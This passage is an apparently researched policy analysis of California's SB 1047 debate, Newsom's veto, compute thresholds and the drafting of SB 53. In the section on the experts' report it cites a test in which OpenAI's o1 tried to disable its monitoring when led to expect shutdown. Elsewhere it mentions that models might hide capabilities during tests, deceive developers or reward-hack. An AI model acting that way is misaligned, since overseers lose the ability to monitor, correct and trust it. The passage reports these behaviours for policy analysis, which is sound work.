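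Lofgren made her argument more fully in an earlier letter to Wiener. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models had led to mass casualties, and cited a paper whose lead author was Kapoor, one of the two main proponents of the product view. She wrote that discrimination, misinformation and sexual deepfakes were already hurting people. According to Kohler, Wiener replied that other bills before the Legislature dealt with many of these problems.

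Bengio and Hinton had written to state leaders on the same day as Lofgren, together with Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist. They admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but considered catastrophe likely enough to justify testing and thought some of the dangers could emerge within years. Investors had dismissed the bill as a response to science fiction. The professors replied that if the risks were fictional, companies should not mind being accountable for preventing them.

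That reply overlooks the cost of compliance, because a company would have to pay for audits and lawyers even if the danger did not exist. How much this matters depends on how large the cost is. Anthropic, which expected to fall under the bill, judged that complying with the amended version was feasible.

Supporters also had some evidence about what models could do. Gandhi cited research in which people modified OpenAI's GPT-4 into a system with rudimentary hacking skills, and reports that AI had given practical help with acquiring biological weapons. This did not meet Lofgren's demand for evidence of actual harm. But a law meant to prevent a first disaster has to be passed before such evidence exists, so her standard would rule out almost any such law.

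Lofgren's objection about testing was harder to answer. Developers had no standard test for whether a model could cause a critical harm, and she thought it premature to base liability on tests and guidance that did not yet exist. Gandhi replied that the bill did not require developers to follow federal guidance, and pointed to detailed recommendations that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published in July, though these were still a draft.

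Anthropic thought the immaturity of the science of AI safety was a reason not to prescribe particular tests, but also a reason to push companies to develop better ones. Bengio and his co-signers compared AI with aircraft and medicines, which government and industry have made much safer. Anthropic wrote that prescriptive rules often work in mature industries such as aerospace, and that AI safety might be ready for them in two or three years.

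SB 1047 partly addressed the problem by letting courts compare a developer with its peers. If nobody had good tests, the duty would have been weak but still possible to meet.

### Should the rules come from Washington?

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 21 that it opposed the bill but supported federal regulation. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wanted federal policies instead of "a patchwork of state laws" (OODA Loop, *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress*). According to Kohler, OpenAI also argued that weapons of mass destruction are a national security matter, which the federal government should handle.

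Lofgren and Eshoo agreed, although they had often defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. They thought AI was different because only the federal government could negotiate with other countries about it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said the bill was premature and duplicated federal efforts.

Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of the bill, as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports. Bengio said he too would prefer federal rules, but that Congress was gridlocked. Gandhi added that passing SB 1047 would not constrain the federal government, since Congress could preempt it at any time. Wiener said he would welcome a strong federal law that did so.

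This argument depended on whether Congress was likely to act. Lofgren said after the veto that Congress was "moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024), but it passed no comparable law in 2024. Some of the bill's industry opponents were also open to alternatives. In a coalition letter asking for a veto, CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include large technology companies, complained of fractured regulation but offered to support an executive order or a different California bill the next year.

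### Anthropic's two letters

In a July letter headed "support if amended," Anthropic promised to support the bill only if the Legislature accepted all its changes. It wanted companies to publish safety protocols but to decide the contents themselves. Before a disaster, the state would mostly make sure that companies told the truth about their protocols. After a disaster, a developer would share liability if its protocol fell short of best practice in a way that contributed to the harm.

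Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the company's safety policy, and they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. Anthropic argued that a state agency with no experience of building frontier models might do worse. But liability after the fact has a weakness as a deterrent, because a developer can't lose more than it owns, and a catastrophe could cost far more than that.

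The table compares some of Anthropic's requests with the text that the Legislature passed.

| Request in July | Final text |
|---|---|
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Done, though an existing agency took over several of its tasks |
| Narrow enforcement before harm to missing protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophes | Penalties narrowed, but injunctions still available more widely |
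| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Done |
| Remove the threat of perjury charges | Done |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours |
| Drop the rules for computing clusters | Kept |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower section | Contractors still covered |
| Delete the catch-all category of critical harm | Kept |

On August 21, the day of OpenAI's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as halfway between the original and the company's own proposal. Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was "not certain of this." He still worried that the Attorney General might overuse injunctions and that auditors would have to interpret vague language about reasonable care.

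Amodei also argued that disclosure was not enough, because a company could publish a very weak safety plan and face only public disapproval. He wanted an additional incentive, such as liability or insurance rules, to make the plans effective.

The company stood to gain from this position because it already had a safety policy of the kind the bill required, and a law would have imposed similar costs on competitors that had none. This doesn't make Amodei's reasoning wrong. OpenAI and Google also had such policies, but they opposed the bill.

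### Which view of AI people argued from

Ng, Li and Lofgren argued mainly from the product view. They wanted the law to deal with particular uses of AI and with harms that had already appeared. Ng also supported more testing of AI systems and measures against deepfake pornography, so he did not oppose regulation in general.

The agent view rarely appears in the letters, even though several of the bill's supporters held it. In his article, Bengio compares AI with cars, electrical appliances and food, and defends the bill as ordinary product regulation. He never mentions that AI might act on its own. Wiener's office helped arrange the article, according to a note beneath it. In the letter he signed with Hinton, Bengio does warn about autonomous agents, but only in one sentence, after a list of ways people could misuse AI.

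Anthropic's letters show a similar pattern. In July, the company named two catastrophic risks: large-scale misuse and AI systems that act autonomously in destructive ways. In its August letter to the governor, it discussed only misuse. Wiener also denied that the bill was mainly about existential threats from AI and pointed to new pathogens and attacks on power grids and banks.

These supporters had probably not changed their minds. Misuse seemed closer in time and was easier to explain to a politician who did not already worry about losing control of AI. Opponents had an incentive to emphasize loss of control instead, and many of them presented the bill as a product of speculative fears. According to Fortune's July article, Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, dismissed a list of the bill's backers as effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about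 human extinction from AI. After the veto, Ng called for regulation based on "science, not science-fiction" in *A victory for innovation and open source*.

Other arguments did not depend on either view. OpenAI's preference for federal law would make sense whether AI is a tool or a potential adversary. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) warned Wiener about lost investment and a weaker American position in AI. Among the bill's supporters, Economic Security California Action's parent organization mainly wanted the public computing cluster. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporter's account, describes that organization as a generic progressive nonprofit whose wish list ended up in the same bill.

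### The opinion polls

Both sides commissioned polls, and the results differed by about 50 percentage points.

| Poll | What the question described | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favors regulation; three polls of Californians | In the third poll, safety tests, and liability for catastrophic harm if a developer had not taken appropriate precautions | 59 percent support in July, 65 in early August, 70 in late August |
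| David Binder Research for the Center for AI Safety; likely California voters | Safety tests before release, and "reasonable safeguards" if a system could be used to cause a catastrophe | 77 percent support |
| YouGov for the Economic Security Project; registered voters across the United States | Almost the same as the Binder poll | 78 percent support; 80 percent wanted Newsom to sign |
| California Chamber of Commerce | A new state agency, fines for small startups, and companies leaving California | 28 percent support, 46 percent opposed, 26 percent neutral |

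The Binder and YouGov questions listed a collapse of the financial system, a power grid shutdown and the creation of biological weapons as examples of what the tests might prevent, but mentioned no costs or objections. Few people would say that a company should release a system that could cause such harm without reasonable safeguards, so the wording made it very easy for respondents to express support.

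The Chamber worded its question less accurately. It described an agency that would "determine how AI models can be developed," although no version of the bill would have created an agency to license models. It also said that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats." Under the final bill, fines of that size were possible only for a company that had used more than $100 million of computing to train a model or spent more than $10 million fine-tuning one, which most people would not consider a small startup.

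The Policy Institute's third question matched the bill more closely because it included both the tests and the liability, but it too left out the opponents' arguments. Respondents who had never heard of SB 1047 had to rely mostly on the pollster's description, so differences in wording probably explain most of the gap between the polls.

Gandhi nonetheless told the House Democrats that 77 percent of likely California voters supported SB 1047, and the sponsors later listed "77% of California voters" as part of the coalition behind it. Those voters had endorsed a three-sentence summary that described AI as something people could use to cause a catastrophe, so their answers do not show whether they also feared that AI might cause one by itself.

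## The governor's veto message and its reasoning

In his veto message to the Senate, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. He did not share some opponents' view that SB 1047 addressed an imaginary problem. He called for safety protocols, "proactive guardrails" and severe, enforceable consequences for "bad actors." He also rejected the argument that such rules had to come from Washington, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted," especially if Congress did nothing.

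These concessions cover much of the bill, which would have required safety protocols and let the Attorney General enforce them. But Newsom didn't explain whom he meant by "bad actors". NetChoice and its allies had used the phrase for people who misuse AI, and it could also mean companies that neglect safety. His message is therefore weak evidence that he accepted liability for developers.

In his veto message, the governor never mentioned AI acting on its own. He wrote of threats that could emerge from "the deployment of AI," which leaves out dangers that begin while a model is still inside the company. This wording reflects the product view, although some of his objections don't depend on it.

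### Newsom's objections

Newsom presented the debate as a choice between regulating by the cost and size of a model and evaluating its actual risks. SB 1047 would have done both. It would have required developers of sufficiently large models to assess them, and the results would have determined whether the developers could release them.

Newsom warned that "smaller, specialized models" might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. The bill did have this gap. Regulators could not have lowered the cost threshold, so a new model that cost $5 million to train would have been exempt however dangerous it was.

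Newsom concluded from this gap that the bill might give the public a "false sense of security." He offered no evidence for this prediction about what people would believe. The same argument would also count against almost any law that deals with one danger at a time.

Newsom next complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions." But the bill set no standards for basic functions. The developer of a chatbot that suggests recipes would have had to find out whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon, but not to show that the recipes were safe. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, disputed Newsom's description and wrote that the bill's requirements mostly amounted to having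 a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. That understates the audits and the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, but it is closer to the bill's text than Newsom's account.

The factors Newsom listed also fit other harms better than the ones in the bill. Sensitive data matters a great deal when a hospital feeds patient records into a model, but someone who asks a general chatbot for help with a pathogen needs no sensitive data and doesn't work in a setting that a regulator would have listed as high-risk. A power grid is an exception, because the setting itself creates the danger.

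Finally, Newsom wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He didn't define the phrase, but on the same day he asked a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li, to produce such an analysis, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). Since he had already agreed not to wait for a disaster, he presumably meant evidence such as test results and trends in what models can do. This is more reasonable than Lofgren's request for evidence that models had already led to mass casualties. However, AI companies hold much of the evidence Newsom wanted, and the tests and audit reports that SB 1047 required would have revealed some of it. Newsom pointed instead to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body whose guidance was voluntary.

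### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor had made a much fuller case for looking at how people use a model. In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, they argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. They compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

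Their first example is phishing, and they extend the argument to biological weapons. Information about pathogens is already on the internet. The hard steps are obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Most questions a terrorist would ask along the way concern ordinary synthetic biology, so only a model that refused to assist with any bioengineering would be certain not to help. Disinformation raises the same problem, because a propagandist can ask an honest model to summarize true news stories and then add misleading context to the summaries.

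They draw four conclusions:

- Defenses against misuse should mostly sit outside the model.
- People deciding whether to release a model should ask how much danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already allow.
- Red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm, should give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. It can't certify that a model is safe, because the answer to whether someone can misuse it is always yes.
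- Outsiders should lead this testing, since a developer has little reason to search for dangers that it can't fix.

The last two conclusions do little to support Newsom's veto. They call for more testing of advanced models by people outside the company, and the essay also supports requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their argument has limits, because some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in any context. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and to "reward hacking," in which a system finds an unintended way to score well on its task. These problems are much closer to what worries people who hold the agent view. A model that has learned to deceive its developer may be unsafe even if a customer wants it for recipes.

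The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. One way to decide where a measure belongs is to ask how many innocent users a refusal would hurt. Refusing to write emails would make a model useless to an office, while refusing to explain how to make a known virus spread more easily would inconvenience a few researchers, who could apply for special access.

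The essay supports Newsom's complaint about high-risk settings but is hard to reconcile with his warning about small models. If danger depends on context, neither a small biology model nor a large model has a fixed level of danger. Calling the small one "even more dangerous" treats safety as a property of the model and objects only to how the bill measured that property.

### Does more compute mean more danger?

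Two months before the veto, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing too fast for a fixed threshold. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Models with 8 billion parameters were beating older ones with more than 170 billion.

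The leaderboard comparison is based on parameters, though, while SB 1047's threshold was based on training operations. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes as much compute as training one with 180 billion parameters on about 670 billion tokens, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Some of the small models' progress therefore came from longer training, which counts toward a compute threshold, but Hooker attributes much of the rest to cleaner data and better methods, which such a threshold doesn't measure.

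Hooker also points out that two models can use the same compute even if only one has had safety training, and that counting training compute omits techniques applied afterward. Letting a model reason at length, search the web or choose the best of many attempts can improve its performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. It is unclear what to count when a product combines several models. No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 as its threshold. She proposes a threshold that adjusts each year to the range of models released, combined with an index of several measures of performance.

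Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept much of this. They say that compute correlates with how well a model predicts its data, which correlates with capability, which in turn correlates with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so compute is only "a very crude proxy" for risk. They defend it as a first filter for picking out the models that deserve a closer look.

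A filter has to work early and with little effort. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and the company that rents out the computers can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Capability tests measure risk better, but nobody can run them until there is a model to test. Developers also can't easily get around a compute threshold, because using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. Heim and Koessler think Hooker's critique doesn't account for this limited role. They also agree with part of the product view. They think bias in hiring or education calls for rules on those uses, and that most requirements in a complete system of AI law should not depend on compute.

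SB 1047 mostly fits Heim and Koessler's scheme because it selected models by size first and then required an assessment. But they also want companies to be able to drop precautions once a model turns out to be harmless. The EU's AI Act lets a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it exceeds the threshold. SB 1047 had no equivalent after the Assembly removed the limited duty exemption, so a developer would have had to keep paying for annual audits of a large model even if it had passed every test. This is a better objection to the bill than the veto message's objection about basic functions.

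### What happened to thresholds after the veto

Events since 2024 have strengthened Hooker's case on several points. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. R1 was trained with about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, less than a twenty-fifth of the compute threshold for coverage under SB 1047.

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations in late 2024 would take about 10^25 two years later.

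SB 1047's cost threshold would have moved in the opposite direction. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, under what they call optimistic assumptions about rental prices. At that rate, the bill's $100 million threshold would have corresponded to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. They also cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If both figures held, by late 2026 the bill would have covered new models only if their training used more than roughly 2.9 × 10^26 operations.

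Training methods have also changed. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on a set of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77 percent after extra training in reasoning that probably used less than 10 percent of the original compute. Developers also use large models to train small ones, and a count of the small model's training compute leaves out the compute used to train the large one. Pistillo and Villalobos, in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), describe such techniques as potential loopholes but think lawmakers can deal with them.

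Inference, the computing a model does when it answers a question, has been the most discussed problem. Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026) measured how far it can replace training. On the same kind of science questions, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens of reasoning to match models that had ten times the training compute and used 111,000 tokens. Extra reasoning stopped helping after a point, and on harder tasks larger models generally gained more from it. So inference weakens the link between training compute and ability but doesn't eliminate it. The study was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international treaty based on training thresholds, but the results are in line with earlier estimates.

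A fixed compute threshold can also come to cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that about 81 models will have been trained with more than 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. A threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would cover a steadier number each year.

Few of these writers want to abandon thresholds. According to the Epoch AI article, the developers that spend the most on compute will probably keep producing the most capable models. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) considers training compute useful for choosing which models to examine but thinks it can't govern what happens once people use them. This is close to Heim and Koessler's original position, though Ansari warns more strongly that the threshold needs frequent revision.

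### A biology model and a recipe chatbot

Newsom's objections are easier to judge with two hypothetical models. A university laboratory trains the first with 2 × 10^23 operations to predict which mutations would help a virus escape the immune system, and posts it online. A large company trains the second, a general chatbot, with 3 × 10^26 operations for $210 million. A supermarket then uses the chatbot in an app that suggests recipes.

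| Trigger | Biology model | Chatbot in the recipe app |
|---|---|---|
| Size: more than 10^26 operations and $100 million | Not covered | Covered, whatever customers do with it |
| Capability: tests show that it could substantially help someone make a biological weapon | Covered, if somebody tests it | Covered if it has the ability, even though the supermarket doesn't use it |
| Use: someone deploys it in a listed high-risk setting | Covered in a listed laboratory, but not on a stranger's laptop | Not covered here, though the same model would be in a hospital |

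The size trigger misses the biology model, and real biology models also fall far below it. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* catalogs 1,196 models released since September 2024. Their estimated training compute, where available, ranges from 10^17 to 10^24 operations, and Epoch thinks progress depends more on data than on compute. Some of these tools may be dangerous. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 of 57 leading tools "Red", meaning high concern. But *We need more empirical research on biological AI model* points out that people have measured little of what these models can do for an attacker. The difficulty of laboratory work may still be the main obstacle.

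The supermarket's instructions limit what its own app does, but not what the model could do for another customer or for a thief who stole the weights. That is a reason to cover the chatbot, as the size trigger does, even though this looks excessive if the supermarket is the only customer.

A capability trigger comes closest to Newsom's "actual risks," but it requires somebody to test the models. Only 2.3 percent of the models in Epoch's database came with a reported evaluation of their risks, and most of their developers are universities, which Li wanted to protect from regulation. Testing every model would burden many harmless projects, so the law would still need a way to choose which developers must test. On the agent view, a model might also recognize the test and hide what it can do.

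A rule that applies based on how a model is used would rightly exempt the recipe app. For the biology model, it would do almost the opposite of what it should, because a drug company that registers its work would have to comply, while a terrorist could download the same file without telling anyone.

Lawmakers could add a separate threshold for biology. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set one at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which would have covered the invented model. Hooker notes that one real model exceeded this threshold by a factor of six without clearly posing more risk than its predecessors, and that a developer could avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data. Heim and Koessler also doubt that compute is the right measure in biology.

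The two kinds of model can also work together. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers what may happen when large general models operate small biological tools. A chatbot that could run the university's model for a novice might make that model much more dangerous. In that case, a rule for large models would be relevant to small ones too.

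### Too little or too much?

Newsom objected in his veto message that SB 1047 ignored small models that might be dangerous, and that it imposed duties on large models doing harmless work. These objections call for opposite amendments. The first is a reason to widen the bill, for example by adding biology models, and the second is a reason to narrow it, for example by exempting recipe chatbots.

SB 1047's failure to cover small models is a poor reason for a veto on its own. A law that leaves out one danger can still reduce another, and the Legislature could have dealt with biology models in a separate bill. Newsom's objection therefore depended on his claim that the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

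The claim that the bill covered too much is a better reason for a veto, since a governor can't send a bill back with amendments. The strength of this reason depends on what compliance would have cost a company that had spent more than $100 million on a harmless model. Newsom gave no estimate, and Anthropic had told him the burden was manageable.

Both complaints could follow from the principle that the law should cover all risky models and no others. But a government can't know which models are risky until someone has examined them, and it has to decide in advance who must examine them. SB 1047 used size to decide this, and Newsom rejected that method without proposing another.

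### The AI bills Newsom signed

Newsom contrasted SB 1047 with the bills he had signed over the previous 30 days, which he said regulated "specific, known risks." His office's press release gives their number as 17 but lists 18, and Foley & Lardner's *Decoding California Recent AI Laws* (2024) also describes 18.

| Subject | Bills | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | SB 926, SB 981, AB 1831, SB 1381 | Make it a crime to distribute realistic fake sexual images that cause serious distress; require social media platforms to take reports; extend child pornography law to AI images |
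| Elections | AB 2355, AB 2655, AB 2839 | Require labels on AI-altered political advertisements; restrict deceptive election content |
| Performers | AB 1836, AB 2602 | Limit the use of digital replicas of living and dead people |
| Health care | AB 3030, SB 1120 | Require providers to disclose AI-written messages about a patient's care; stop insurers from letting AI replace a clinician's judgment |
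| Schools | AB 2876, SB 1288 | Bring AI into the curriculum; set up a working group on AI in education |
| Transparency | AB 2013, SB 942 | Require developers to describe their training data and provide tools for identifying AI-made content |
| Definitions and privacy | AB 2885, AB 1008 | Define AI in state law; confirm that privacy rights cover personal information stored in AI systems |
| State government | SB 896 | Requires disclosure when the state communicates using AI, and a study of threats to infrastructure |

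Thirteen of the 18 laws concern a particular use or setting, as the product view recommends. The two transparency laws are exceptions, because they put duties on developers however customers use the product. Newsom also signed a law with a size threshold, AB 2655, which applies to online platforms with at least a million users in California. But the number of users is a fairly direct measure of how many people a deceptive video could reach, while training compute is much less closely related to harm.

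Of the 18 bills, SB 896, which Newsom signed on the day of the veto, is the closest in subject to SB 1047. It requires the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, to analyze how generative AI could threaten critical infrastructure, including in ways that might cause mass casualties. The office was already studying energy systems with frontier AI companies, and Newsom told it to examine water next and then communications. The law focuses on places where an attack or failure would do the most damage, as Narayanan and Kapoor would advise, but it makes the state responsible for investigating the risks. None of the 18 bills required developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities or to hold back a model that failed.

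## How SB 53 was drafted and cut back in 2025

SB 53 grew partly out of expert advice that Newsom requested on the day he vetoed SB 1047. He asked Fei-Fei Li, who had written against the bill; Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Their working group released a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version on June 17. Reviewers of the draft included Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, who are among the best-known proponents of the agent view and the product view, respectively. Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote the report, took no position on any particular bill.

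### "Trust but verify"

The experts called their approach "trust but verify." They said the state should draw on what developers know about their own models, since nobody else knows as much, but outsiders should be able to check the developers' claims.

They based this partly on the history of other industries. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but from the 1950s the companies publicly emphasized doubt. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on cigarette packs. Much of the truth came out through lawsuits, and a 1998 settlement cost the companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. ExxonMobil's scientists likewise predicted global warming fairly accurately while the company called such predictions speculative. The experts concluded that disclosure is necessary but not sufficient. A company can still mislead people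 about the evidence, so someone independent has to check it.

They used the early internet to argue for acting soon. In 1988, graduate student Robert Tappan Morris released a program meant to count the computers on the network. It copied itself beyond his control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of those computers within a day. Researchers had warned about such weaknesses for years, but policymakers had dealt with incidents one at a time, and the flaws became part of the internet's foundations.

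Some commenters on the draft objected that AI companies already publish safety policies, while tobacco companies hid what they knew. The experts agreed that the two industries' motives might differ. But a published policy doesn't show whether the company follows it, so there is a case for outside checks even if AI companies have good motives.

Newsom had complained that SB 1047 lacked a basis in evidence. The experts defined evidence broadly, to include simulations, historical comparisons and tests in which people try to make a model misbehave, as well as harms that have already happened. They pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage.

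The agent view also appeared in the report, which the governor himself had commissioned. Bommasani and colleagues listed loss of control, along with AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, among the risks with unclear but growing evidence, and wrote that the evidence had grown even since March. In one test they cited, OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable its monitoring 5 percent of the time when it was led to believe that it would be shut down for pursuing its goal. The experts did not think such results showed an immediate danger, but they concluded that oversight should extend to models that companies have not yet released.

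They gave lawmakers advice on four main tools:

- Developers should disclose more, usually to the public, about their training data, safety and security practices, tests before release and the effects of their models in use. In a 2024 index of major developers, the average score for transparency about reducing risks was 31 percent.
- Independent researchers should be able to test models without risking a lawsuit or a ban. Many companies' terms of service prohibit such tests.
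- Lawmakers could protect whistleblowers who report a danger even if the company has broken no law. Covering contractors might improve accountability but would cost more.
- Developers should have to report serious incidents, and users should be able to. The definition of an incident should be narrow at first, so that important reports don't get lost among trivial ones.

### Size as a first filter

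The experts only partly supported Newsom on thresholds. They agreed that training compute is a poor measure of risk by itself, for several of the reasons Sara Hooker had given and because it ignores how companies distribute models and how people use them. But they thought compute might work as an easy first filter for finding developers that deserve closer attention. SB 1047 used it roughly that way, although their report describes the bill's threshold as based only on cost.

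The experts were more wary of thresholds based on company size, which could miss a small company with a powerful model, such as DeepSeek, and catch a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. They considered test results and effects on society more promising because these are closer to the actual risk. But there was no agreement on which tests to trust, and the developer of an open model may not know how people use it. The experts shared Newsom's dissatisfaction with size as a measure but had no replacement ready.

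In *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), the government-relations firm MultiState wrote that it was surprised by how closely the draft's principles resembled the vetoed bill. Both covered published safety plans, outside checks, incident reports and whistleblowers. But the experts did not recommend SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models or its shutdown requirement.

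### From a placeholder to a transparency law

Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, before the working group released its report. The first text, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), only declared an intent to pass safeguards for frontier models, possibly using the group's findings. He planned to follow it with a detailed bill in about a month, according to KQED's *California Lawmaker Ready to Revive the Fight Over Regulating AI*.

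At the end of February he replaced the placeholder with a bill on CalCompute, the public computing cluster, and protection for whistleblowers at AI developers, both of which SB 1047 had also covered. The new version had no rules on safety plans or incident reports. The Senate passed it by 37 votes to 0 on May 28 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). That vote is weak evidence of senators' support for regulating frontier models, because most of the regulation was not yet in the bill.

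Wiener added transparency requirements to SB 53 on July 8, three weeks after the final report. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he credited the experts' recommendations. A week before the amendment, the US Senate had rejected a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. The amended bill required any developer that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model to publish a safety protocol and a report on each new model. Developers also had to tell the Attorney General about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The bill defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident or course of conduct.

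Wiener had already given up the most disputed part of SB 1047. He ended one social media message announcing the amendments with "No liability," MultiState reported. Developers would pay penalties for breaking the disclosure rules, but the bill would create no new liability for harm their models caused. Wiener made this concession before the new text's first committee hearing, so it was not among the cuts that followed.

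On July 16 the Assembly's privacy committee made the bill stricter. Its consultant, John Bennett, listed the changes in *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Developers would have to hire third-party auditors every year starting in 2030, disclose whether they could shut down their models, and report incidents within 24 hours if there was an imminent threat. The state would publish yearly summaries of the reports.

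### The cuts of August and September

The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews bills that cost the state money and decides in private which of them will reach the full Assembly. The committee approved SB 53 on August 29 by 11 votes to 1, with amendments that appeared in the September 2 version of the bill. On September 5, the Assembly adopted a much more extensive rewrite.

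It is not publicly known who wrote most of the edits. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news outlet, that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. He also said Anthropic had given technical help and Wiener had held talks with TechNet, a trade group. In an interview on September 17, Wiener said he could not recall many of the details. When the outlet asked his staff why the amendments were made and who had worked on individual edits, a spokesperson replied that they were "unable to answer these questions."

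*Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* attributed the cuts to "opposition concerns" but did not specify which opponent had asked for which cut.

The Legislature removed the audit requirement. Large developers instead had only to describe their approach to using outside assessors and report how far those assessors had been involved in assessing each new model. Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for the change, and its date is unclear. The California Legislature's (2025) analysis of the September 2 text no longer mentions audits, so the Appropriations Committee may have removed them in August. The change removed much of the verification from an approach the experts had called "trust but verify." It made less difference in the short term because no developer would have needed an auditor until 2030.

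The September 5 rewrite also made theft or unauthorized modification of model weights reportable only if it led to death or injury. In July, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) had given "theft of sensitive technical details" as an example of an incident that companies would have to report. SB 1047 would have required a report if a theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, and a similar New York bill, then awaiting its governor's decision, took the same approach.

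The experts' advice to start with a narrow definition offers some support for this change. But Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model could train away its safeguards. The company can't retrieve the copy, so a warning would be most useful before anyone is hurt. It isn't known who asked for the injury requirement.

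Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Three trade groups still complained that $1 million was too much for a possible "paperwork error." This suggests that they had wanted lower fines, but there is no public evidence that they negotiated this figure. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The San Francisco Public Press calculated that the new maximum came to $20,000 per death if an incident killed 50 people. This is misleading because the fine punishes a company for breaking the disclosure rules or its own safety framework, not for the deaths. The victims' families could still sue under other laws.

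More is known about the whistleblower section. The September 2 text protected employees and contractors. The September 5 version protected only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who worked on something else and came across a danger would no longer qualify under SB 53, though California's general whistleblower law might still apply. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, another sponsor, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team on this point because they worried that insiders might reveal proprietary information. Gandhi thought the concern was partly legitimate. The three trade groups objected to any special whistleblower rules for a single industry.

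The table lists other changes between July and the final text.

| Subject | Earlier text | Text passed |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the definitions | The Attorney General could change which developers the law covered | The Department of Technology makes recommendations to the Legislature |
| Smaller models | Some duties extended to foundation models below the compute threshold | Only models above 10^26 operations |
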